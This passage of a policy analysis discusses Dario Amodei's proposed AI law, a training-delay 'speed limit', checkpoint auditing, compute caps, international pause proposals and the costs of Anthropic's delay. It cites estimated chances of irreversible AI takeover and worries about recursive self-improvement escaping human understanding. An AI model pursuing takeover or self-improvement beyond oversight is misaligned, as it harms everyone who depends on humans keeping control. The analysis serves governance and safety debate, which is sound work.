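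The estimates also assume that no rival overtakes the company that waits. If Anthropic waits alone and a competitor is three weeks behind, the world gains at most three weeks, however long Anthropic delays.

### The law Amodei proposed

Amodei wants Congress to make several of these measures compulsory. His outline has five principles:

- **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would publish serious incidents.
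- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to accept them, as Anthropic already has.
- **A speed limit.** Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
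- **Pacing.** The government could block models that reach certain levels of capability unless safety and security had improved to match.

The outline includes pacing and covers what companies do with models before release, whereas Anthropic's October draft concentrated on releases. The outline would let states go further in most areas. Amodei opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm, so a company that obeyed the new law could still be sued for carelessness. Mowshowitz, who had attacked the October draft, strongly agreed with him on both points.

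Amodei called the speed limit a "control rod", after the rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor. He thinks recursive self-improvement may soon be possible without human intervention or understanding, and he wants the limit to prevent that.

The limit would be hard to write into law because developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training and could use an early one during the final version's delay. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that companies send an auditor a short digital fingerprint of each checkpoint. Until a fixed number of days had passed, a company could use that checkpoint only for safety testing and further training. The auditor could allow earlier use in an emergency, such as when a patched model is needed to stop a harmful one.

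Even a well-enforced 60-day wait would fall short of the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped for in September. Gould and Bostock estimate that it would delay superintelligence by 126 days, or 2.1 days for each day of waiting. At that rate, gaining a year would take a wait of nearly six months. It would probably take longer, because they found a higher gain of 2.6 days per day for a 14-day wait, which suggests that the gain per day falls as the wait lengthens. The agency's power to lengthen the wait therefore matters more than the initial 60 to 90 days. In August, the AI Futures Project had suggested nine months.

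Lifland and his colleagues support the first three principles and find the waiting period promising, but they would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research than judge whether each model's safety has kept up with its capabilities. Under one version of their August proposal, a company would devote at least 70% of its computing power to serving customers and 25% to safety research that it publishes, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Anthropic did nearly the opposite in the first half of 2026, when it spent about 80% of its computing budget on future models. An auditor can check these percentages more easily than a claim that a model is safe, and a company has less room to dispute them, but the limits would slow safe progress as well as dangerous progress.

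OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a different limit. Developers would agree not to push a model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, below a common level until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, thought this would help, but less than other measures would. Companies could game the number, and perplexity doesn't measure progress made after pretraining. Anthropic's delay has a similar weakness, because it holds back one stage of development while the others continue.

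### Whether America can make the risk small alone

Amodei rarely mentions international coordination in the essay, and Lifland infers that Amodei thinks a slowdown in America alone could make the risks of AI "very small". Lifland's group thinks making the risks that small would take many years. It does not believe anyone is a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help.

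If a delay of many years is necessary, America can't delay alone for that long without losing its lead. In August, the AI Futures Project estimated that lead at four to eight months. It estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn a lot from American models and methods and would have fewer new ones to copy during a pause. A domestic slowdown could therefore gain about a year at most, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades.

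Amodei's own estimate of the lead, rarely more than 6 to 12 months, implies a similar limit. He proposes export controls in response, and according to Mowshowitz he supports three bills on them. Such controls might lengthen the lead, but they would have to lengthen it considerably to allow two years, and much more to allow the many years Lifland wants.

A domestic slowdown could still be worthwhile. In one example, the AI Futures Project supposed that racing through takeoff at full speed carries a 75% chance of AI taking over irreversibly, and that strict American regulation could cut this to about 40% while keeping the country ahead of China. On these illustrative numbers, regulation would be an enormous improvement, but the remaining risk would be far from "very small", which is why the group can support most of Amodei's proposals and still reject his optimism.

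The group would rather stop AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China was determined to race anyway, America would resume as slowly as it could without losing. The group's larger plan, which Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July, would delay superintelligence until 2040. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about AI, have drafted a similar agreement. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict large training runs and dangerous research. It would include inspections because neither side trusts the other.

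Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to think safe AI was impossible. Lifland thinks safe superintelligence will take longer than the race allows, not that it is impossible, so Anthropic could agree with him completely and keep building without breaking that promise. A stricter promise would commit Anthropic to stop if it concluded that it could not make its models safe in the time it had.

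Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, put the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows down, and argued for aggressive pacing or a pause within 6 to 12 months. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board, thought an AI takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. On Jurkovic's dates, a 60-day waiting period would lengthen the remaining time by nearly a third, while the pretraining delay would lengthen it by less than 1%.

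### What the delay cost Anthropic

The delay's value as a costly signal depends on what Anthropic gave up, which is hard to estimate. At its rate in the first half of 2026, Anthropic spends about $2.2 billion on computing for future models in six weeks. Most of that money is not lost, because the company can use the processors for smaller experiments or for customers. It probably loses more by releasing a model late, since rivals release new ones every few months.

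Investors did not seem worried by the delay. Parekh, citing a Reuters report, wrote that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, to $98.85, after dipping below their $83 offering price the week before. One morning's trading is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay, since the price may have moved for other reasons and investors may have liked the proposed law. But if announcing a delay raises a company's share price, a company that cared only about money might announce one too. The essay appeared less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, too late to reduce the amount the company raised.

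Outsiders also can't easily tell how much Anthropic changed its plans. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on the later stages of training anyway. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. METR's embedded evaluators are well placed to check. A third commenter, RogerDearnaley, thought OpenAI's safety problems that autumn had slowed it by about the same amount. If he is right, Anthropic may have lost little ground to its closest rival.

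Moving more than 100 people is harder to explain as publicity. Researchers who can train frontier models are scarce, and their absence will slow Anthropic for as long as they stay in their new jobs. A company that wanted only good headlines could have announced the delay without reassigning anyone.

The 14-day wait slows Anthropic's research very little at present but would slow it far more during takeoff. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment and can end it at any time. Like the promise to pause that Anthropic withdrew in February, its willingness to wait while the delay matters little is weak evidence that it would still wait during takeoff.

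In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) thought the 14 days so inadequate that they nearly left him speechless. He supposed that six more generations of Claude would pass before people lost the ability to stop AI. Anthropic would then gain only 84 days, even if all progress ceased during each wait. He objected most to Amodei's refusal to adopt the longer wait unless competitors do, because he thinks a company that may be about to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay doing so.

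The marginal-risk argument gives Amodei a partial defence. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would eventually put Anthropic about four months behind where it would otherwise have been, more than the usual gap between American companies. A 14-day wait would set it back about five weeks. But interpolating between these estimates gives a setback of roughly ten weeks for a 30-day wait, and a company with a three-month lead would still be ahead after that. The danger of falling behind therefore justifies a limit on how long Anthropic waits alone, but does not explain why the limit is 14 days.

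Anthropic also had an option between a short delay and stopping for good. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) suggested that one company stop all frontier training runs, and perhaps small-scale capabilities research, then resume if the others did not follow. Its researchers would work on alignment and products in the meantime. Anthropic has done part of this by postponing one run and moving staff, but its small-scale research continues, and it has not made the restart depend on what its competitors do. A pause on Irving's terms would be a bigger sacrifice and would put more pressure on rivals, because they could extend it by joining.

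Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit that works on AI standards, had asked for something similar when companies temporarily changed pace earlier. He told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". The training delay is still ad hoc, because Anthropic chose its length and will judge for itself in January whether security and alignment have improved enough to start. If Anthropic then extends the delay while its rivals release new models, it will be much harder to dispute that the delay puts it at a disadvantage.
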